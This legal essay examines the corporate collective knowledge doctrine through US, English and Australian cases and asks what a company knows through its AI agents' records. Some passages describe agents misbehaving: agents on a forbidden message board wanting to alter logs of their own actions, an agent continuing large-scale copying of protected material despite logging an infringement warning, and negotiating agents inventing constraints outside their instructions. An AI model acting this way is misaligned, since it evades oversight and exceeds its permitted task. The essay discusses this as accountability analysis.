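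In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes upheld a jury's conviction of the bank on 31 counts. He rejected the bank's argument that several small cheques were several small transactions, because the regulations defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash and each visit involved only one transfer.

The bank was guilty only if it willfully failed to report, which required knowing about the duty and intending to disobey the law. The trial judge told the jury to determine the bank's knowledge by adding up what all its employees knew in the course of their work. If three employees each knew a different facet of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all three. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. Bownes called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide up their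 work and could otherwise claim innocence whenever no single employee had put the information together.

The jury considered willfulness separately. It could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to do what was needed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. To judge indifference, jurors could consider how the bank informed its staff about the law, whether it checked that they complied, and how it carried out its policies.

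Lawyers dispute whether the case needed aggregation. The branch's two head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report. A bank auditor had discussed multiple transactions with them, and a memo in May 1983 had told all head tellers and branch managers to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. A former teller testified that one of the two, Patricia Murphy, once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the court seems to have relied on Murphy's willfulness, for which the bank was responsible under the ordinary rule.

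They are probably right that nobody had to combine different employees' knowledge, but Murphy's decision doesn't fully explain the verdict. The testimony about it covered only one occasion, but the bank was convicted of 31 violations. The jury also acquitted both head tellers of aiding and abetting the failure to report. Jurors may have thought the organisation was indifferent even though no individual had committed a crime. Bownes allowed for this. He pointed out that staff had suspected McDonough of avoiding the reporting rules, and that their failure even to inquire could amount to flagrant indifference.

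The facts also involve less split knowledge than later accounts suggest. According to the opinion, one teller handled each withdrawal and saw the full amount. Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* instead describes a customer who used different tellers, so that none of them saw the total. The instruction allowed the jury to add together employees' knowledge of a legal requirement, not their knowledge of separate withdrawals.

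### The Science Applications case

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials, under contracts that restricted conflicts of interest. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts while also working for companies involved in a recycling project. A jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment and made 17 false statements. It awarded $78 for breach of contract and put the government's loss at just under $2 million. The trial court tripled that loss under the False Claims Act and added $577,500 in penalties.

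In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (SAIC), Judge Tatel (2010) overturned the verdict on the false claims because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Congress wanted to reach executives who shield themselves from learning about false claims, but not to punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. The instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

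Tatel thought that a jury could still find that SAIC had scienter, based on what particular employees knew or on the company's systems and structure, and sent the case back for a new trial. Under his ruling, plaintiffs may also be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by showing that a contractor's structure prevented it from learning facts that made its claims false.

Tatel distinguished the Bank of New England case partly because the guilty intent there had depended on specific employees, but mainly because the Act already covers the problem that had led Bownes to approve aggregation.

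### Misleading investors

Courts have also been reluctant to pool knowledge in securities fraud, where a company is liable for a false statement to investors only if it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Posner gives the example of a clerk who accidentally overstates a company's earnings and senior managers who believe the figure and publish it. Even if the managers are careless not to notice the mistake, the company has not committed fraud. Posner therefore looks at the officials who made or approved a statement, or supplied information for it, rather than at everything the company's employees knew.

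A plaintiff doesn't always have to name the guilty official. Posner imagines that General Motors announces sales of a million SUVs in a year when it sold none. Whoever approved such an announcement would almost certainly have known it was false.

Posner reasoned in the same way about Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks. The company told investors that demand for its main product was strong and that the product's successor was "available now". According to the complaint, Tellabs was sending customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of the old product that they hadn't ordered, and it shipped none of the new one during the period in question. Posner found it "very hard to credit" that no senior manager involved in these statements knew they were false. He was ruling on the allegations, before any trial. His inference was that at least one official knew the whole truth,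 so it doesn't help a plaintiff when that knowledge really was divided among several people.

### Facts, awareness of wrongdoing and intent

"Collective knowledge" can refer to adding up different employees' knowledge of facts, awareness of wrongdoing or intent. In the example of the two employees, the facts are that the company filed a certificate and that it had a conflict of interest. Awareness of wrongdoing would be realising that the certificate was false, and intent would be a purpose, such as deceiving the agency.

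Adding up the facts that employees know is the least controversial approach, but it doesn't give the company the conclusions that follow from those facts. In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, Diamantis imagines two bank tellers at different branches who each know that a customer has withdrawn $5,500. It is the same customer, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. If the bank knows only what each of them knows, it has three facts, but it doesn't know that it must file a report until someone realises that the customer is the same and adds the two amounts. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), Diamantis compares this to being handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96. You have all the information you need to tell whether you have five dollars, but you don't know until you do the sum.

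Courts that apply the doctrine therefore have to treat the company as knowing a conclusion as well as the facts behind it. They also need to limit which conclusions count, because infinitely many follow from any set of facts. Without a limit, a company would count as knowing everything that follows from its employees' combined knowledge, which logicians call distributed knowledge, however hard it was to work out.

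Awareness of wrongdoing is often a conclusion of this kind. Anyone who knew about both the certificate and the conflict could see that the certificate was false. But combining what the two employees knew would not create an intent to deceive the agency. Employee A believed the certificate and Employee B had never heard of it, so neither had such an intent.

Courts mostly observe this difference in the cases that Nyquist and colleagues collect. In 1990, a federal court in Pennsylvania held that employees' knowledge could be added together but specific intent could not. Massachusetts courts accept collective knowledge as proof that a company knew something, but not that it acted intentionally or recklessly. When prosecutors charged the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric with violating pipeline safety rules, they told a grand jury to consider the actions of all its employees. The judge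 refused to dismiss the charges, but later told the trial jury that it could find that the company acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

The difference is less clear when the law counts indifference as a form of willfulness. In several older cases, trucking companies had a specific duty under safety regulations, and their employees collectively knew of violations that the companies did nothing about. This knowledge was direct evidence that the companies had disregarded their duty, but it would be much weaker evidence of an intention to defraud someone.

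### What US prosecutors and courts do now

Legal writers disagree about how widely courts have accepted the doctrine that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Elliott thinks most federal appeals courts have adopted it, though they seldom use it. Diamantis thinks few courts have adopted it. They may be counting different things, since a court can state the doctrine in a case where one employee knew enough anyway. Nyquist and colleagues find scattered support for it, but no case in which pooled knowledge alone proved criminal intent when each employee was innocent.

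Federal prosecutors have recently moved away from the idea of collective knowledge. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct and not on collective knowledge theories. In December 2025 he and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. Galeotti said there could be exceptions.

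Nyquist and colleagues, lawyers in private practice writing in March 2026, expect this to have little practical effect because the doctrine was already narrow. They still advise companies to remain careful, because the policy could change before the time limit for bringing charges runs out, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors. Federal prosecutors could also argue that a company kept its departments apart on purpose.

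### England and Australia

In criminal cases, English courts traditionally looked for a company's "directing mind", meaning the people senior enough for their state of mind to count as the company's own. The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass*, from the early 1970s. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had run out of the cheaper packs, and its manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that he was not part of the company's directing mind, so Tesco could rely on the defence that someone else was at fault. The test makes large companies hard to convict, because the people who run them are often not involved in the work that goes wrong.

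The Privy Council took a more flexible approach in 1995, in the *Meridian* case from New Zealand. Two investment managers had used Meridian's authority to buy a large stake in another company without telling Meridian's board. The law required a company to disclose such a stake once it knew it had one. Lord Hoffmann held that courts should ask whose knowledge is meant to count as the company's under the particular law. In this case the managers' knowledge counted, because otherwise a company could escape the duty if its board paid little attention to what its managers bought. This is close to Pettigrew's pluralism, on which the facts that matter about a group depend on the purpose of ascribing a belief to it.

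Parliament went further for economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company is now guilty of such a crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Senior managers include people who play a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so the rule covers managers well below board level. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rule to all crimes.

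All three English rules attribute to a company what particular people did or knew, and none provides for adding together what several innocent people knew. In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong argues that this leaves English law without a stable way to deal with faults spread across an organisation. He thinks courts have already begun to examine companies' systems in cases about parent companies' duties. But those cases concern negligence, so they are weak evidence of how an English court would decide what a company knew.

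In *Productivity Partners* (2024), Australia's High Court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct against a college that had removed safeguards from its process for enrolling students, many of whom took on government loans. Cheong reports that Justice Gordon, with support from two other judges, took a systems-based approach to the company's responsibility. Justice Edelman, writing separately, reasoned that a company's procedures can show its intentions, and that its knowledge can be "implicit in a system" even if no individual's knowledge counts as the company's.

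Inferring a company's state of mind from its processes resembles the functional account of group belief. If a company designs a process that foreseeably harms people, and keeps using it after the harm becomes obvious, the process is good evidence of what the company is prepared to do. But a harmful process can also be a mistake. A court needs to know why the company adopted it and how it responded to the results, and that evidence will often come from individual employees.

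### Whether courts should add knowledge together

The best reason for aggregating employees' knowledge is that companies could otherwise benefit from keeping their staff ignorant. As Diamantis points out, a company can spread information so thinly that nobody knows enough for a conviction. An internal audit can help a company prevent crimes, but it can also give the company the knowledge that makes an otherwise lawful act a crime. If courts never combine employees' knowledge, a company increases its legal risk by connecting its records.

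Opponents can reply that the law already covers companies that avoid learning the truth, which is how Tatel dealt with the problem in the Science Applications case. But it is hard to prove why a company is organised as it is, and most companies divide their work for ordinary reasons, so they can benefit from split knowledge without having planned it. Recklessness isn't always enough for liability either. Posner notes that US securities law requires actual knowledge that a statement was false when the statement is a prediction.

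Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that courts had implicitly allowed aggregation only where the company was willfully blind, meaning it deliberately avoided finding something out. Elliott objects that this is contradictory. The employees in these cases already have the information, so if the company is a single mind, it both knows what it is doing and avoids knowing it. But the contradiction arises only if the company knows everything that follows from its employees' information. A company can have all the pieces and still deliberately avoid putting them together, just as a person can leave a worrying letter from the bank unopened.

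The main objection to aggregation is that it punishes negligence as if it were knowledge. In one of Elliott's examples, an employee of a tax firm files a return without realising that some of the information in it is false. A colleague knows, but is off sick that day. If the firm knows everything that either employee knows, it has knowingly filed a false return, even though nobody did anything wrong. Penalties for knowing wrongs are often severe. SAIC faced $78 for breach of contract but roughly $6.5 million for false claims.

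Defenders of aggregation can answer that the company chose to divide the work and profits from doing so, so it should pay for the connections that make the division safe. That is a good argument for requiring companies to maintain those connections and penalising them when they don't, but it doesn't show that a company without them knew the facts it failed to put together. The law could impose a separate duty to check, with smaller penalties, and reserve the penalties for knowledge for cases where someone in the company knew or the company deliberately kept the facts apart.

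Diamantis proposes a compromise in which courts would consider how much it would have cost the company to build a system that collected the scattered information and drew the conclusion, and how common such systems are among similar companies. In his example of the two tellers, a program that totals each customer's withdrawals across all branches might be cheap, and most banks might already have one. If so, the bank would count as knowing that it had to file a report. It would not count as knowing this if the only way to find the connection were to have lawyers read every employee's email.

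Elliott would also examine whether the company's systems could take in and respond to the information that the law required. The tax firm could escape liability by showing that missing the warning went against its policies, provided it normally followed them.

Both proposals would give companies a reason to connect their records without making them responsible for every conclusion their employees could have reached together. But a company that could easily have found something out may still not have known it, so both tests seem better suited to deciding what it should have known. Comparing a company with its competitors could also excuse a failure shared by the whole industry. If no firm checks its safety records before answering customers, each can point to the others as evidence that it should not have been expected to.

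## Imputing to a company what its AI agents know

If the parts supplier's three agents were human employees, a court that accepted the collective knowledge doctrine, as in the Bank of New England case, could add together what the ordering clerk and the tester each knew. Because all three are software, there are no employees whose knowledge the court could add together.

### Why the ordinary rules stall

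Imputation depends on a legal relationship between an agent and a principal, the person or firm for whom the agent acts. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains that the law generally reserves the role of agent for humans and legal entities such as companies. A computer program is only an instrument through which somebody acts. Agency also requires the agent to agree to act for the principal and under the principal's control. A language model can write "I agree", but it has no legal capacity to take on an agent's duties. The systems that engineers call "AI agents" are therefore not agents in law.

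Criminal law adds a further obstacle because most crimes require both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* sets out. If an employee knowingly ships a dangerous batch, her guilt can pass to the company, but if software ships it, there may be no guilty mind. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, whose attention had been on a streaming device.

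Petrin thinks real gaps in liability will be rare, because harm can usually be traced to a company's failures in designing, testing or supervising a system. He sees two exceptions. In one, everybody took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable. In the other, the offence requires specific intent or knowledge that no human or company behind the system had. The parts supplier's customer could probably sue for negligence without proving that the firm knew anything. But a claim of fraud, or a penalty for knowingly selling a dangerous part, would fall under the second exception.

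### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when only its software had acted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut its platform off from outside market prices. B2C2's program then sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. The programmer had chosen that price as a fallback for times when the program had too few orders to work from. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

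A contract can be void if one side is fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other side knows. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through. The majority therefore asked what the programmer had known or believed, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had not expected that only people making a mistake would trade with it at that price, and that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

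The majority's approach suits a program that does only what its programmer wrote. Someone at B2C2 typed in the number 10 and could explain why, but nobody typed in the answer that batch 40 is safe at 90 °C. The developer who trained the model had never heard of valve V, and whoever wrote the sales agent's instructions may have done so months before the test. The relevant facts arrived after the programming, so the programmers' minds are the wrong place to look for them. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence.

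In an experiment in Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent*, pairs of AI agents negotiated 100 simulated software licences without templates or suggested tactics. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Another AI system ran the experiment and did the first evaluation with little human steering, so the details deserve some caution. A court that asked what the agents' programmers had in mind would find nothing about those ceilings. Lord Mance's question suits such agents better, because it doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw when writing the program. But a court can use it only to decide what a person who saw the facts would have concluded, and at the parts supplier nobody saw them together.

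No court seems to have ruled on whether a company knows something that is only in its AI agents' records, but newer law has removed some excuses. Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against a chatbot company proceed. The court focused on how the company had designed the chatbot and did not need to decide whether the chatbot had a mind. In Europe, the AI Act regulates how firms build and use AI but leaves most questions of liability to other laws. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a harm. Petrin, writing in May 2026, saw no sign that courts or legislatures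 were about to recognise AI systems as legal agents.

### Two firms to test the proposals

Scholars have proposed several ways to fill the gap, and two versions of the parts supplier show how they differ.

The unsearched firm is the supplier as described so far. Its agents share a store that holds both valve records. Software could find the records in seconds, but nobody has set up the sales agent to look for them.

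In the divided firm, the owner gives each agent its own data store and blocks all messages between agents so that the sales agent can never learn of a bad test result.

### Perrier's measure of corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, defines what a company knows by how efficiently it can retrieve information and how reliable the result is. The definition draws on the theory of extended cognition, which holds that a notebook or phone can be part of someone's mind if it functions as memory. On this view, a fact that a company can find in milliseconds is much closer to being in its mind than one that archivists would need a month to find.

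The measure applies to a "pipeline", a series of steps that finds records, draws a conclusion and checks it. A pipeline's score is

s = (1 − e) / (1 + T/R),

where T is the average time it takes, R is a reference time suited to the situation, and e is the chance that it goes wrong. If errors at the different steps are independent, 1 − e is the product of each step's chance of success. The company's score for a claim is that of its best available pipeline. If the score reaches a threshold, which depends on the legal context, the company counts as knowing the claim. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a small simulation.

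Suppose software at the parts supplier could search for batch 40 and then for valve V. One model would then draw the conclusion and another would check it, and the whole process would take 5 seconds. Each search finds the right record 95 per cent of the time, the first model reasons correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the check works 99 per cent of the time. The chance of success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.876. With a reference time of 60 seconds, the score is 0.876 / (1 + 5/60), or 0.81, so the firm counts as knowing that the batch is unsafe. The table compares this with an employee who reads the files for an hour and is right 95 per cent of the time.

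| Pipeline | Score if R is 10 seconds | Score if R is 60 seconds | Score if R is one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 5 seconds | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Employee, one hour | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The result depends heavily on the reference time. In Perrier's simulation, a firm with an old keyword search correctly answered one question in 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, while a firm with a modern system took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. Those scores imply a reference time of about 10 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, only the firm with the modern system counted as knowing the answer, but it is hard to see why a difference of four seconds should matter to a court. A better reference time would be how long the firm had before its answer could do harm. If the customer planned to run batch 40 the next day, an answer after an hour's reading would have been soon enough.

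The assumption of independent errors can also fail. If the model that checks the conclusion is a copy of the one that drew it, both may make the same mistake.

Perrier connects the score to existing legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a reliable enough pipeline. It has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing because it should have known, if it could have run one but didn't. It is willfully blind if it deliberately avoided a search that would have taken little effort and was almost certain to succeed. The firm that didn't search therefore has constructive knowledge that batch 40 is unsafe, which seems right.

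The divided firm is harder because none of its existing pipelines can reach both stores. If only existing pipelines count, its score is zero and the owner's plan has worked. Perrier clearly doesn't want this result, since he lists moving documents to a place that company-wide searches exclude as a sign of willful blindness. In another example, a bank has constructive knowledge because it had the data and staff to build a better fraud detector, though it never built one. The score must then cover pipelines that a company could reasonably have built. That is sensible, but a court would have to decide what was reasonable before it could calculate the score, much as it would under Diamantis's test of what it would have cost to collect the information.

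### Tracing the system's conduct to people

Gervais and Nay ask who should answer for an AI system's conduct. They conclude that the system is not a legal person but that its conduct can count as somebody else's. The law already does something similar with animals, since the owner of a dog known to be dangerous can be liable for a bite without anyone deciding what the dog intended. They reject personhood for AI partly because it could let the people in control shift blame to something that no court can meaningfully punish.

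They give five factors for treating a system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose: how much it acts on its own initiative, how persistently it pursues a goal, how much its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A system might meet the standard for a civil claim but not for a criminal one. A firm that gives a system a broad task takes on the risk of how the system carries it out, as it would with a human agent.

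The firm therefore can't disown the answer its sales agent gave without checking, because it invited customers to rely on it. This makes the statement the firm's, but doesn't establish what the firm knew. To determine that, Gervais and Nay look to the people who deployed the system. Those people may have been reckless if they knew that the system answered safety questions without checking, and willfully blind if they refused to test it. If nobody had noticed the problem, the firm may only have been negligent.

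The divided firm's owner might not count as willfully blind, though he seems an obvious case. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires both a deliberate effort to avoid learning a fact and a belief that the fact is highly probable. The owner deliberately avoided test results in general, but he may never have suspected that valve V, or any other particular part, was dangerous. Avoiding information more thoroughly would give him even less reason to suspect a particular danger. Recklessness fits him better, because he knew that some tests would turn up dangers and arranged for customers never to hear of them.

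Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to find evidence of such choices. They treat an AI system as if it had aims and foresight, but only to "look through" it to the people who shaped it. The goals a developer built into the system are evidence of the developer's intent. What the system could predict is evidence of what people should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. An investigator then draws a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with arrows for instructions and design choices, and judges how much each instruction or choice contributed to the harm.

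In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Suppose the system's log contains a warning that infringement is likely, followed by a note that the system is continuing because of its objective. The developer can't then claim that the infringement was unforeseeable, just as a drug company can't say that about a side effect its own trial data predicted. A user who didn't know the other agents existed would bear little of the blame.

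The log of the firm that skipped the search contains no such warning, because no agent drew the conclusion, so evidence about safeguards is more useful here. Mukherjee and Chang use Judge Learned Hand's formula, which says it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a search costs 2 cents and one unchecked answer in 100,000 leads to an injury costing $500,000. The expected loss is $5 per answer, so leaving out the search was careless.

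At the divided firm, the access settings and the owner's instructions would show who separated the agents and perhaps why. But the separation prevents the system from producing warnings, which would be the best evidence of foresight. An investigator could work around this by connecting copies of the stores and asking the customer's question again. If the agents at once replied that the batch was unsafe, that would show that the firm needed little more than this connection to get the answer.

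Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that what a model learned in training could count towards what its developer should have foreseen, though they leave the courts to set the limits. Those limits would have to be tight, because training data drawn from much of the internet contains warnings about almost everything.

### AI as part of the corporate collective

A more direct solution is to include AI systems among the sources of a company's combined knowledge. Diamantis has proposed treating an algorithm as an employee when a company substantially controls and benefits from it. Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, objects that an employee can depart from what the company wants, whereas an AI system is an extension of the company's design. She would treat it as part of the "corporate collective", so courts could add its information to what employees know.

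Under this approach, both firms have all the facts, and the divided firm gains nothing by keeping its agents apart. No other proposal deals with the owner so easily. But the main objection to aggregation, that it punishes carelessness as if it were knowledge, applies here on a much larger scale. A data store can hold millions of records that no person has ever seen, far more than the few hundred results a tester might remember.

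AI agents can also depart from a company's design. If everything they know is imputed to the company, then OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while its staff did not. If the ordinary limits on imputation also applied to AI agents, the company would be treated as knowing about the valve test, which was the testing agent's job, but not what agents told each other on a message board that the company had forbidden. Those limits should not protect a company that noticed such a board and ignored it.

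### A duty to inquire

A court could hold both firms responsible without deciding that they knew batch 40 was unsafe, if the law required them to find out. Under Hand's formula, a firm would have to search its records before making a statement or decision that could hurt someone, if the search costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. On the figures above, the firm would have to run a 2-cent search but not a $3,000 search through paper archives, unless a complaint or a failed part had made danger more likely.

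The duty would apply to the divided firm too, but connecting its stores has drawbacks beyond the price of software, since firms often have good reasons to keep agents apart. A hospital's billing agent shouldn't read patients' notes, and OpenAI tried to isolate its agents as a precaution. A firm can often keep the separation and still let the necessary warnings through. The supplier's testing agent could post each valve's temperature limit on a list that the sales agent can read, without sharing its other files. If a narrow channel like this would have been enough, privacy or security is a poor excuse for not providing one.

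But as searching gets cheaper, such a duty could make firms liable for everything they store. A firm that bought a better search system would become responsible for millions of old emails, while a firm with poor software could argue that searching was too expensive. Perrier's measure has this effect, because a faster or more accurate pipeline can raise a firm's score but never lower it. Firms might respond by deleting records or refusing to buy good search tools.

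A company can search its AI agents' records far more quickly when it has a specific question. Finding out whether batch 40 is safe at 90 °C takes two searches, but finding every danger implied by any two records in a store of a million would mean checking about 500 billion pairs, which would take nearly 16 years at a thousandth of a second each. People would also have to review the results. If a system raised 10,000 possible problems a day and each took an employee five minutes to check, the company would need more than 100 people working on this full-time. The duty to search should therefore begin when a customer asks, the company makes a decision, or a warning arrives, and any estimate of its burden should include the time people spend on false alarms.

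To avoid penalising firms that buy better search tools, courts could consider which tools were reasonably available to a firm of that kind, not just which ones it owned. Firms would then gain nothing by keeping a bad search system. Rules on how long firms must keep safety records would stop them from deleting awkward ones. If breaching the duty to search carried smaller penalties than knowledge does, courts would not treat a missed search as fraud.

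Hindsight remains a problem despite these replies. After an injury, it is obvious which two records somebody should have compared. A court would have to decide which searches the firm had reason to run before the injury. That is easy if a customer had already asked the question those records would answer, as at the parts supplier, but much harder if nobody had asked.

### Records of what each agent wrote and read

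No court can apply such a duty without knowing what the agents did. Gervais and Nay recommend that regulators require logs, records of which version of a system was running, and reviews after incidents. For agents that share a store, the logs should cover at least the following:

- for every entry, which instance wrote it, in what role, when and from what source;
- for every answer, which searches the agent ran, which records it opened and which searches found nothing;
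- for every limit on access, who set it, when and why.

Together, these logs would make it possible to distinguish cases that look the same to the customer. If the sales agent never opened the two records, the firm failed to inquire. If it opened both and still said that the batch was safe, the firm was using the information, and there is a much stronger case that it knew. If the agent searched and found nothing because somebody had filed the test under the wrong name, the firm at least tried to find out. The log of access limits is the best evidence of why the divided firm's agents could not communicate with each other.

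A firm should also record how well its searches work. Perrier proposes a "validation certificate" that uses a cautious upper limit on the error rate instead of the rate observed in tests. One way to calculate the limit is to add √(ln(1/d) / 2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of test questions and d is the accepted risk that the true rate is above the limit. If a search fails on 5 per cent of 1,000 questions and d is 0.05, the upper limit is about 8.9 per cent. With 100 questions and the same failure rate, it is about 17.2 per cent, so a firm that tests little can't claim much reliability. The test questions also have to resemble those that customers ask.

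Good logs can be used against the firm that keeps them, which gives the firm a reason not to keep any. Gervais and Nay suggest that when a firm controls a system but can't reconstruct what the system did, courts could draw adverse inferences, meaning they could assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the firm. Agents should not be able to edit the logs, since agents on the July 2026 message board wanted to alter the record of their own actions.

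### Somebody who answers

The instance that told the customer batch 40 was safe may have shut down a minute later. It cannot pay compensation, and a fine would not deter it. Several companies may also have contributed, including the model's developer, the company that built the sales software and the supplier that used it. The customer dealt only with the supplier, so it makes sense for the supplier to answer first and recover what it can from the others. The model's developer had no access to the valve records, so nobody should treat it as having known what they contained.

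A named person at the supplier should be responsible for what the agents tell customers. The Tempe case shows how this can go wrong, because the easiest person to blame may be whoever is sitting nearest to the machine. The named person should be able to read the logs, change how the agents search and take them out of service. The firm should still pay for the harm, because otherwise it could protect itself by appointing a junior employee to take the blame.

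Naming someone also allows the ordinary rule of imputation to apply, because the firm can be treated as knowing what that person knows. Suppose the agents must alert her whenever a record contradicts what the firm has told a customer. Once she has read that valve V fails above 80 °C and that batch 40 contains it, the firm knows too, and we don't need a theory of what software can know. If she leaves the alert unopened for a month, the log will also record that.
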